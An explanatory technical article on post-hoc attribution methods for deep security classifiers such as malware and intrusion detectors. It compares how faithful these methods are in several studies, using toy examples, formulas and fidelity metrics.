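# Why explanations of deep security classifiers are often unfaithful and can be manipulated

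## How a security classifier's verdict is explained

A security classifier is a model that labels a file, a network flow, a log sequence or a piece of code as harmful or harmless, or sorts it by type of threat. Many are deep neural networks, which compute a score through many steps of learned arithmetic without giving a reason for it. People who use them therefore run a second procedure after the classifier has decided, which produces a post-hoc explanation of which parts of the input drove the score. Security researchers have used such explanations since the late 2010s, and over the same period have found that many do not accurately reflect what the classifier did and that an attacker can change what they show.

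Suppose a mail gateway passes a PDF to a classifier, which returns a score close to 1 for "malicious". An analyst, often in a security operations centre, has to decide what to do about the alert and asks why the file was flagged. Classifiers of this kind are a standard test case in the literature. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, trained one on 4,999 malicious and 5,000 harmless files and reached an accuracy of 98.64%. The network's input is a set of 135 features measured from the document, such as the number of object markers and JavaScript markers. Guo and colleagues changed every nonzero value to 1 so that large counts would not skew the training. This limits what any explanation can tell the analyst, because a file with one JavaScript marker and a file with fifty have the same value for that feature.

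Some security classifiers take logs or code as input instead of a table. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) trained a network called DeepLog on the logs of a distributed file system. Its input is a window of ten events, each belonging to one of 29 types, and it raises an alert when the next event is not one it predicts. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt DAMD, an Android malware detector, for their tests. DAMD takes an app's raw bytecode as input, which can amount to 520,000 features for one app.

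The choice of network tends to depend on the type of input. A multilayer perceptron, the usual choice for feature tables, connects every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. A convolutional network passes small overlapping windows over the input to detect local patterns, such as a revealing sequence of instructions. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of earlier elements, so the effect of an event depends on what came before it.

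### What an attribution is

The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is an attribution. Warnecke and colleagues define an attribution for an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a classifier with output f(x) as a vector r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is the relevance of feature i to f(x). A positive rᵢ counts towards the verdict and a negative one counts against it. For the flagged PDF, the vector has 135 signed numbers, and an analyst would typically look at the top ten.

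This definition doesn't specify what "relevance" means, and the methods define it differently. Many of them need a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the suspected cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, include the baseline in their definition of attribution, reasoning that people blame a cause by imagining the situation without it. For the PDF classifier, the obvious baseline is a row of zeros, though this is a convention, since no real PDF has zero objects and zero pages.

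The methods also differ in the access they require. White-box methods use the network's internal parameters, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. An outside auditor querying somebody else's detection service therefore has to use a black-box method. Warnecke and colleagues point out that in practice the same system often computes both the prediction and the explanation, so the parameters are available for a white-box method.

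A detector small enough to work by hand makes the differences visible. It has two indicators, each present (1) or absent (0), and its score is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

so that either indicator is enough for a full score and the second adds nothing. Think of them as `count_js` and `count_javascript`, two of the 135 PDF features. A JavaScript action in a PDF normally carries both markers, so training could quite easily produce a detector that needs only one of them. The flagged file has both, x = (1, 1), and scores 1. The baseline (0, 0) scores 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this shape to show how explanations fail once a score has reached its ceiling.

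### Methods that open the network

One of the earliest white-box methods takes the gradient,

rᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes by a very small amount. At (1, 1) the toy score is already at its ceiling, a nudge to either indicator moves nothing, and each receives 0. A common variant, gradient times input, uses rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ to bring in the size and sign of the feature. Here it multiplies 1 by 0. The analyst would have a file with the highest possible score and no reason for it.

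Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets round the ceiling by starting from the baseline. It moves along a straight line from x′ to x, takes the gradient at each step, averages those gradients and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

On the toy detector, the point a fraction α of the way along the path is (α, α), with score min(1, 2α). The gradient for each indicator is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each indicator receives the average, 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is f(x) − f(x′). Attributions sum to this difference for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes along a path must sum to the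 difference between its ends. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The steps pass through inputs that no file can produce, such as "half a JavaScript marker".

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the score and then hand it down layer by layer. Each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

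Rᵢ = Σₖ ( aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ ) · Rₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to k. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a conservation rule. Bach and colleagues were clear that conservation alone guarantees little. They built a rule that conserves relevance perfectly and yet gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that no feature could ever count against a verdict.

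Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the ε version of relevance propagation equals gradient times input when all the network's nonlinearities are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Agreement between the two methods on such a network therefore gives an analyst no additional evidence. On the toy detector, the ε version returns 0 for each indicator. If the network computes the ceiling as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU outputs 0 for the flagged file, so the whole score comes from the constant 1, which isn't a feature an analyst can investigate.

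DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also makes a backward pass, but it first runs the baseline through the network and records every neuron's activation. It then distributes differences from those reference values. In Ancona and colleagues' notation,

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵍf(x) / ∂xᵢ

where ∂ᵍ denotes ordinary backpropagation with one substitution: at each nonlinearity σ, the local slope gives way to the average slope between baseline and input, (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′). In the toy network the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, an average slope of 0.5, and each indicator receives 0.5. One backward pass thus gives the same answer as Integrated Gradients here. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good on simple models and poor on recurrent networks with gates that multiply signals together, where DeepLIFT no longer satisfies completeness. DeepLog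 is a network with such gates.

Sundararajan and colleagues also object that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can give different attributions to two networks whose outputs are identical for every possible input. If so, retraining a malware detector could change its explanations without changing any of its verdicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these formulas, however, lists the DeepLIFT rule above as free of this defect. The claim by Sundararajan and colleagues is safer to believe because they give a counterexample.

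### Methods that only query the classifier

Occlusion is the simplest black-box method. It sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the score drops:

rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Removing features one at a time takes 135 extra queries for the PDF classifier. On the toy detector, this method gives each indicator a relevance of 0, because when either one is removed, the other keeps the score at 1.

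LIME removes many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate perturbations, altered copies z of the input with random features switched off, and send each copy to the classifier. They weight the copies by their closeness to the original and fit a simple linear model g, the surrogate, to the scores that come back. Its coefficients are the attribution. Formally, g minimises

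Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here D is a distance, σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates, for instance by capping how many features they use.

The toy detector has only four possible inputs, with scores 0, 1, 1 and 1. A linear fit that weights all four equally comes out as 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The coefficients look sensible. But for the flagged file this surrogate predicts 1.25, a score that the detector cannot produce, and it misses by 0.25 on the other three inputs as well. The weights matter too. If each missing indicator halves a copy's weight, the coefficients fall to one third each, and if the weight of the empty file goes to zero, so do they. Somebody has to choose σ, and nothing in the detector dictates the choice. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a classifier is strongly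 non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user, and on the toy detector that would at least give a warning. (LEMNA, the method that Guo and colleagues designed for security classifiers, fits a mixture of several linear models instead of one.)

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to split a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the score is the payout. Write v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

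φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

summed over all sets S that leave i out. This is the average amount that feature i adds when the features arrive one by one, over all possible orders of arrival. With two indicators there are two orders. Whichever arrives first adds 1, the latecomer adds nothing, and each averages 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only attributions that work by adding up feature effects and have all three of these properties: the attributions sum to the actual score (local accuracy), a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows in every context never loses credit. The proof takes the definition of an absent feature as given. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the features in S. Because this is hard to compute,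 they approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which is plainly false for `count_js` and `count_javascript`.

The exact sum is also out of reach for most security inputs. With 135 features it can involve 2¹³⁵ sets, about 4 × 10⁴⁰. Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, therefore samples perturbations and fits a linear model as LIME does, with a different weight for each copy:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

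where k is the number of features still present and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k features out of n. When all features are present, or none, the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the true score at both of those points. On the toy detector the forced fit predicts 0 for the empty file and 1 for the flagged one, as it should. For a file with a single marker it predicts 0.5, and the true score is 1. Local accuracy is a statement about the total, and a surrogate can satisfy it while being badly wrong about what happens when one feature goes away. There are white-box members of the family as well: Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, passes Shapley values back through the network in the manner of DeepLIFT.

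### What the same numbers can hide

A second toy detector has the score max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it flags a file only if both indicators are present. At (1, 1) it scores 1, the same as the first detector.

| Method | Access | Either indicator is enough | Both indicators are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | white-box | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | white-box | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Relevance propagation (ε rule) | white-box | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
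| Occlusion | black-box | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | white-box | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | white-box | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Unweighted linear fit | black-box | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SHAP | black-box | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion distinguish the two detectors, but their attributions sum to 0 or 2 when the score is 1. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP produce attributions that sum exactly to the score, but they give both detectors the same result, 0.5 for each marker. An analyst cannot tell from these values whether a detector would still classify the file as dangerous without one of the markers, although only one of the two detectors would.

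The choice of baseline also changes the result. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the product x₁ · x₂, which is similar to the second detector. A zero baseline gives each feature half the credit, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second feature. They argue that neither answer is an error, because each is correct for the comparison its baseline sets up. That seems mathematically right, but it is less helpful to an analyst, who sees a ranked list of features and usually no mention of a baseline.

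### Fidelity, plausibility, stability and robustness

Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier actually used. Anyone can check it on the first toy detector because the formula is visible, but even there the result depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Giving each marker half the credit accurately describes how the score went from 0 to 1, but poorly predicts the effect of removing one marker. Giving each marker zero credit predicts that effect well but is a poor account of how the score reached 1. Nobody can read the formula of a network with 135 inputs and two hidden layers, so fidelity has to be estimated with indirect tests.

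Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what an expert expects. Suppose the toy detector's second indicator were `author_dot`, a feature that records dots in the document's author field, instead of the second JavaScript marker. An explanation that put all the weight on JavaScript would look right to most malware analysts, but it would be wrong because the detector treats the two indicators alike. A faithful explanation would put half the weight on dots in the author field, which would look like a malfunction. Experts do judge explanations by plausibility. Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware specialist with over ten years' experience the top features that eight explanation methods gave for a PDF classifier. The specialist would keep only the methods that ranked image-position features first. That was one person in one interview, but the reaction is natural, and it favors methods that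 agree with the expert, whether or not the classifier relied on image positions.

Stability means that the same method gives the same explanation for the same input on repeated runs. White-box methods such as Integrated Gradients are stable because they perform a fixed sequence of calculations. Methods that rely on random sampling are not stable. For example, estimating the toy detector's Shapley values from a single random order of arrival can give (1, 0) on one run and (0, 1) on the next, and the estimate settles at (0.5, 0.5) only when averaged over many orders. A stable method can still be unfaithful, as the gradient is when it returns (0, 0) for the first detector on every run.

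An explanation is robust if it stays tied to the verdict when someone tries to separate the two. Suppose a file contains JavaScript and has no dots in its author field. The detector scores it 1, and occlusion correctly puts the full weight on the JavaScript. An attacker then types a name with a dot into the author field. The score is still 1 and the JavaScript is still there, but occlusion now reports 0 for both indicators, and the JavaScript's share under Integrated Gradients drops from 1 to 0.5. Both methods are still correct in a sense, since the file now holds a redundant reason for its detection. But the analyst has lost the lead to the JavaScript, and the attacker needed only one keystroke to remove it.

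### Why a small error costs more here

Many attribution methods come from image recognition, where rough answers are good enough. Guo and colleagues point out that a person can still understand why a picture was classified as an orange when the highlighted area is blurred at the edges, whereas one wrongly highlighted byte in a program can lead to a serious misreading. Their example is a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code. Given the bytes 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, it correctly marks 83 as a start, and LEMNA ranks the 90 just before it as the main reason. On x86 processors, 90 is an instruction that does nothing, which compilers use as padding between functions, and 83 ec 4c reserves memory for the function that follows. An engineer who trusts the explanation will expect the network to make mistakes on programs compiled without padding. If the highlight had fallen two bytes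 later, on ec, the same engineer would conclude that the network relies on the instructions that open a function, and would not think to test for padding.

The same difficulty arises with logs, where an explanation suggests which entry to investigate first. For one ten-event window that DeepLog flagged, Bhusal and colleagues found that the gradient gave the most weight to event 4, a notice that a block of data is arriving. Integrated Gradients gave the most to event 10, which records that the process handling a block is shutting down. An analyst with only the gradient's explanation would have started with event 4. A specialist in log analysis thought event 10 was the right choice and was surprised to see event 4 ranked at all, though this is again a judgement of plausibility.

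## How fidelity is measured, and how the methods score

VulDeePecker is a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. It flags one snippet in its data that reserves a buffer for 50 wide characters and then uses `memmove` to copy 100 into it. Warnecke and colleagues ran two explanation methods on this verdict. Integrated Gradients highlighted `wmemset`, a call two lines earlier that fills the source array. LIME highlighted `memmove` and gave `wmemset` a negative score, as evidence against a vulnerability. A C programmer would probably find LIME's explanation more plausible, because the overflow happens in the `memmove` line, but that doesn't show which call the network relied on. Finding out requires altering the code and running the network again, and almost every test of fidelity does some version of this.

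### Removing, keeping and transplanting features

The most common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how the classifier's score falls. Warnecke and colleagues call the result descriptive accuracy:

DAₖ(x) = f_c(x with x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k most relevant features according to the explanation, and f_c is the score for the class c that the network originally predicted. The tester computes this for k = 1, 2 and so on, and plots the results. If the explanation picked out the features the classifier used, the curve drops steeply, so a small area under it indicates a faithful explanation.

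How a feature is deleted depends on the type of input. In a table of features, it is set to zero. For the bytecode that DAMD takes as input, Warnecke and colleagues overwrote instructions with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker they replaced code tokens with vectors of zeros.

LEMNA also uses a deletion test and adds two others. The keep test holds the top features at their original values, randomizes every other feature, and checks whether the classifier still returns the original label. The transplant test copies the top features into a randomly chosen sample of the opposite class and checks whether that sample's label flips. On the PDF classifier, transplanting five of the 135 features flipped the label in about 75% of cases.

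These tests can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose both toy detectors flag a file that has both JavaScript markers, and the explanation names only `count_js`. If the detector needs only one marker, deleting `count_js` leaves the score at 1, so the explanation fails the deletion test. Keeping only `count_js` also gives a score of 1, so it passes the keep test. If the detector needs both markers, deleting `count_js` lowers the score to 0, so the explanation passes the deletion test, but keeping only `count_js` also gives 0, so it fails the keep test. The deletion test checks whether the named features were necessary for the verdict, and the keep test checks whether they were sufficient. An analyst may care about necessity when predicting how an attacker could evade the detector, and about sufficiency when looking for enough evidence to act on.

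Deletion, keeping and transplanting use only the order of the features. A fourth test also uses the size of the attributions. It picks random groups of features, adds up the attributions in each group, deletes the group, and correlates the sums with the drops in score. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, use this version:

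faithfulness = corr over groups B of ( Σ rᵢ for i in B , f(x) − f(x with B at its baseline) )

A value of 1 means that the attributions predict the drops perfectly up to a constant factor, and a negative value means that groups with higher attributions tend to matter less. Because the correlation ignores the constant factor, it can't show whether the attributions are the right size. Across the four possible groups of markers (none, either one, both), the attribution (0.5, 0.5) has a correlation of about 0.82 on both toy detectors, even though they respond in opposite ways to losing one marker. Doubling the attribution to (1, 1) leaves the correlation unchanged.

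### Why sparsity belongs beside fidelity

An explanation that marks every feature as important is of little use to an analyst, however well its top few hold up under deletion. Sparsity measures how few features an explanation marks. Warnecke and colleagues scale the relevance values to lie between −1 and 1, draw up a normalised histogram h of them, and compute the "mass around zero":

MAZ(r) = ∫₋ᵣʳ h(t) dt, for r between 0 and 1

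The curve shows the share of features whose relevance lies within r of zero. For a sparse explanation, it rises steeply as r increases from zero, so a large area under the curve is good. The area equals 1 minus the average absolute value of the scaled relevances. If ten of the 135 PDF features have full relevance and the rest have none, the area is 125/135, or about 0.93. If all 135 have full relevance, it is 0.

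Sparsity doesn't depend on which features an explanation marks, so it isn't enough on its own to judge an explanation. On DAMD, plain gradients had a sparsity of 0.949, yet deleting the instructions they ranked highest barely affected the classifier (an area of 0.858, where 1 would mean no effect). An analyst would have had a short list of instructions that mattered little. An explanation that marks too many features is easier to notice. For one app from the GoldDream malware family, relevance propagation gave 14 instructions a scaled relevance above 0.2, while LEMNA did so for 2,048. LEMNA includes a penalty that pushes neighbouring features towards equal weights, which makes sense for code but spreads relevance over long stretches of it.

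### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues applied both measures to six explanation methods on four rebuilt classifiers. Drebin+ labels Android apps from thousands of features, such as permissions, API calls and network addresses, and its dataset has 129,013 apps. Mimicus+ is the PDF classifier. The DAMD dataset has only 2,123 apps, while the VulDeePecker dataset has 39,757 code snippets, each limited to 50 tokens. The classifiers were mostly correct, with accuracies from 0.908 to 0.994.

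| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean deletion area (lower is better) | Mean sparsity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 | 0.886 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 | 0.873 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.772 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 | 0.867 |
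| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.612 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.757 |

Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation score best on both measures. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to white-box methods using information inside the network that black-box methods can only estimate. They recommend the two methods for security work in general, and LIME when the network's parameters are unavailable.

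About 70% of LIME's average shortfall against Integrated Gradients comes from DAMD alone. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME 500 perturbed copies per input, and an app in DAMD can have 520,000 features. A linear fit with 500 data points and half a million unknowns has infinitely many solutions, so the penalty term determines which one LIME returns. On the two systems where 500 copies exceed the number of features, LIME is much closer to Integrated Gradients. LIME scores 0.257 against 0.206 on Mimicus+, and 0.571 against 0.574 on VulDeePecker, where it is narrowly the best of the six methods. The DAMD result is therefore strong evidence against using LIME with few perturbed copies on very long inputs, but weaker evidence that black-box explanation is inherently less faithful.

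SHAP is harder to defend because it does badly on small inputs too. One reason is how harmful and harmless features are distributed. Switching off features often makes a malicious app look harmless, but it rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. If every perturbed copy of a harmless app stays in the same class, the regression has nothing to fit. This could be why SHAP returned a row of zeros for one harmless Drebin+ app. Warnecke and colleagues found that only 31% of the harmless apps in that dataset had at least 5% of their perturbed copies classified as malicious.

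The table has no row for deleting features in random order, so the middling scores are hard to judge. The LEMNA paper did include a random ordering, and LIME did no better than chance on its PDF classifier. LEMNA scored well above LIME there, but well below it on Mimicus+, a rebuild of the same classifier on the same data. The original study gave LEMNA six linear components and the rebuild gave it three. Either that difference or another implementation detail was enough to reverse the order.

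### Correlation scores, and a ranking that does not hold still

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by correlation and also assessed several other properties. Monotonicity checks whether the score keeps rising as features are added back in order of importance. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. For sparsity, they applied the Gini index, a measure economists use for income inequality, to the attributions. Complexity is the entropy of each feature's share of the total attribution.

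| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.777 | 0.271 | 0.183 | 0.875 | 2.207 |
| GradientShap | 0.746 | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.875 | 2.201 |
| Occlusion | 0.676 | 0.276 | 0.408 | 0.743 | 2.712 |
| Gradient times input | 0.668 | 0.271 | 0.315 | 0.874 | 2.217 |
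| DeepLIFT | 0.667 | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.873 | 2.218 |
| LIME | 0.217 | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.562 | 3.473 |
| SHAP | 0.171 | 0.012 | 0.390 | 0.426 | 3.759 |
| Gradient | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.726 | 0.443 | 3.731 |

GradientShap is related to Integrated Gradients but averages over several baselines drawn from the data. With natural logarithms, an explanation that spread its weight evenly over nine features would have a complexity of 2.2, and SHAP's 3.759 corresponds to about 43 features. As in the earlier results, Integrated Gradients ranks first and SHAP is near the bottom.

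The score rises from 0.105 for the gradient to 0.668 for gradient times input, even though both methods start from the same gradients. The difference is probably due to absent features. A feature whose value is already zero can have a large gradient, but deleting it changes nothing, so any weight it gets lowers the explanation's score in a correlation test. Multiplying by the input removes that weight. It is less clear why plain gradients did so well on Mimicus+, where they tied with relevance propagation at 0.213. Part of the reason may be that the deletion curve depends mostly on the top of the ranking, while the correlation depends on all of it.

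Integrated Gradients, which led in the two older studies, came last in a later study of intrusion detection. Kalakoti and colleagues used real alerts, collected over 60 days by the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, to sort groups of alerts into "important" and "irrelevant". It classified 3,985 of 4,000 test cases correctly. They compared four explanation methods on 2,000 of those cases, and the faithfulness correlations averaged 0.756 for DeepLIFT, 0.421 for LIME, 0.396 for SHAP and 0.176 for Integrated Gradients. The scores for Integrated Gradients also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so for many alerts the correlation must have been near zero or negative.

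DeepLIFT's first place is surprising, because Ancona and colleagues had found its approximation poor on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. The ranking also depends on the test, even within this one study. On monotonicity, DeepLIFT scored 78.4%, Integrated Gradients came second with 73.7%, and LIME came last with 59.6%.

Kalakoti and colleagues also measured what they call reliability. Analysts at the centre named five features they use to judge an alert, such as how many times a day its detection rule fires, and the researchers counted how many of the five each method ranked at the top. DeepLIFT again did best, averaging 0.675, and Integrated Gradients did worst, averaging 0.341. This score measures plausibility, although the paper treats it as validating the explanations. A network can reach 99.6% accuracy using features that no analyst looks at, and a faithful explanation of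 that network would get a low reliability score.

The most recent comparison moves the order again. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, averaged over four datasets of network traffic and put SHAP first for a deep network. (The order shifted once more when they made the explanation methods respect protocol rules in their queries.)

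| Study | Test | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | deletion area, lower is better | 0.431 | not tested | 0.582 | 0.823 |
| Bhusal and colleagues | correlation, higher is better | 0.777 | 0.667 | 0.217 | 0.171 |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | correlation, higher is better | 0.176 | 0.756 | 0.421 | 0.396 |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | correlation, higher is better | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

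Some of this movement arises because studies use the same name for different methods or tests. For SHAP, Warnecke and colleagues ran the black-box Kernel SHAP, while Kalakoti and colleagues ran the white-box Deep SHAP. The correlation tests also differ, since El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with their average values rather than with zeros. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) had already reported a similar problem in image recognition, concluding that metrics designed to measure the accuracy of explanations appear to measure different properties. A team choosing an explanation method for its own detector would therefore do better to run several tests on that detector than to adopt the method that scored best in another study.

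### Agreeing with a classifier is not the same as explaining it

Some researchers instead use "fidelity" to mean how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) describes an intrusion detector whose last stage is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. To explain the forest, Alzubi and Stahl trained one decision tree on its predictions. The tree gave the same label as the forest more than 99% of the time on two benchmark datasets, which they report as high fidelity. The forest is not a deep network, but researchers apply the same measure to malware classifiers of other kinds. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) uses a tool called TRUSTEE to produce small "high-fidelity" trees, which it describes as approximating a black-box model's internal behavior.

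A surrogate can match a detector's outputs while relying on different features. In the PDF data of Warnecke and colleagues, `count_javascript` is present in 88.0% of the malicious files and 6.0% of the harmless ones, and `count_js` in 83.4% and 5.2%. If the two markers overlap as much as those percentages allow, a detector that uses only `count_js` and a surrogate that uses only `count_javascript` would agree on about 97% of files. Yet every explanation taken from the surrogate would name a feature that the detector ignores, and an engineer who removed that feature to test the detector would see no change. With 135 features, many of them correlated, a surrogate could match the detector even more closely without using the same features.

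High agreement is useful for predicting a model's output on similar traffic or for summarizing its behavior as rules for an audit. It becomes misleading when someone assumes that the forest uses the same rules as the tree, because their predictions can differ once an attacker changes one marker and not the other.

LIME and LEMNA have a local version of the same measure, which is the surrogate's error on inputs near the one it explains. The LEMNA paper reports typical errors of 0.0264 for LEMNA and 0.1178 for LIME on the PDF classifier, so LEMNA approximated the classifier much more closely. But in the deletion test on Mimicus+, LIME was better at identifying which features mattered. The two studies set LEMNA up differently, so this comparison is only suggestive, but such a result would be expected occasionally if approximating a classifier and explaining it are separate abilities.

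### Grading occlusion by occlusion

Deletion and correlation tests have a circularity problem, which is clearest for occlusion because its attributions are themselves drops in score. If a correlation test also deletes features one at a time and uses the same baseline, it compares the list of drops with itself, and the correlation is exactly 1 for any classifier unless all the drops are equal. Bhusal and colleagues got 0.676 for occlusion, so their test presumably deleted features in groups or used a different baseline, but occlusion still ranked third of eight methods.

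Bhusal and colleagues judged occlusion's explanations for PDF malware to be poor. Its top two features were the time zone and timestamp of the document's creation date, followed by a count of cross-reference markers and the number of US-letter page boxes. Neither JavaScript marker was in the top ten. The researchers gave occlusion the lowest overall rating of the eight methods and warned that a method with inaccurate explanations can still get high scores.

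The low rating does not show that occlusion was wrong about the classifier. One reason is that occlusion gives zero to both of two markers when either is enough, as in the first toy detector, and the two JavaScript counts are almost entirely redundant. The creation date is also a plausible choice. Warnecke and colleagues found a creation time zone in 99.9% of malicious files and 85.5% of harmless ones, and Integrated Gradients, which doesn't delete features one by one, also placed it among the top features for malicious files on Mimicus+. A classifier trained on such data may well use it. Because of the circularity, the 0.676 is not independent evidence, and the specialist's dislike of the features can't serve as that evidence instead.

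The problem also affects methods other than occlusion. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) relays the general criticism that a deletion test needs a baseline and favors methods that use the same baseline internally. Warnecke and colleagues deleted features from a feature table by setting them to zero, which is also the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients. That could explain part of its lead over plain gradients, which use no baseline, but not its lead over LIME and SHAP, which also set features to zero. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used average values in their test. Integrated Gradients still started from zero, while SHAP used a background of sample data and ranked first. This result is consistent with a baseline effect, but they did not isolate that effect from the other differences between the methods.

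Several checks make a deletion score easier to trust. The easiest is to compare it with the score for a random ordering. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that, in image research, common deletion tests often cannot reliably distinguish established methods from randomly generated relevance maps. Another check is to delete the least relevant features first. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that some methods score high in one order and low in the other. It also helps to look at the whole curve. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the fidelity score for one tree-based model stayed at about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, whether the test removed 3 features or 82, so it gave no reason to prefer either method.

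The most direct way to check fidelity tests is to build a network whose correct explanation is known in advance and see whether the tests rank the most accurate explanation method first. *AttributionLab* (2023) did this with images. The tests' rankings agreed substantially less with the known answer when deletion produced inputs unlike the training data. The same problem could affect tests on PDF classifiers, because a PDF with half its features set to zero seldom resembles a real file.

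## Why explanations miss what the classifier used

Every post-hoc method has to infer what a classifier used by making assumptions about how its score behaves. Security classifiers violate several of those assumptions.

### A straight line on a curved surface

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a linear surrogate, in which every feature adds a fixed amount to the score. A deep network may be linear only in a very small region around the input, and Guo and colleagues point out that random perturbations easily land outside it. Binary features make this worse because they can't change slightly. The surrogate then averages over regions where the score behaves differently, and its coefficients may not describe any of them.

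*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) reports that in about 20% of explanations, the score from LIME's surrogate differed from the random forest's own probability by more than 0.4, which is enough to change a probability of 0.9 to 0.5. A user would have had trouble noticing these errors because LIME displayed the surrogate's coefficients but not its prediction.

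How badly a linear surrogate fits depends on the data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.886 on a diabetes dataset but only 0.297 on California house prices, where a tree-shaped surrogate reached 0.960. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also reports significantly lower errors than LIME's on all its datasets. As with the decision tree fitted to a random forest, these comparisons measure how well a surrogate imitates the model, not whether it identifies the right features. So many repaired versions of LIME now exist that Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) wrote a survey, *Which LIME should I trust?*, to help people choose among them.

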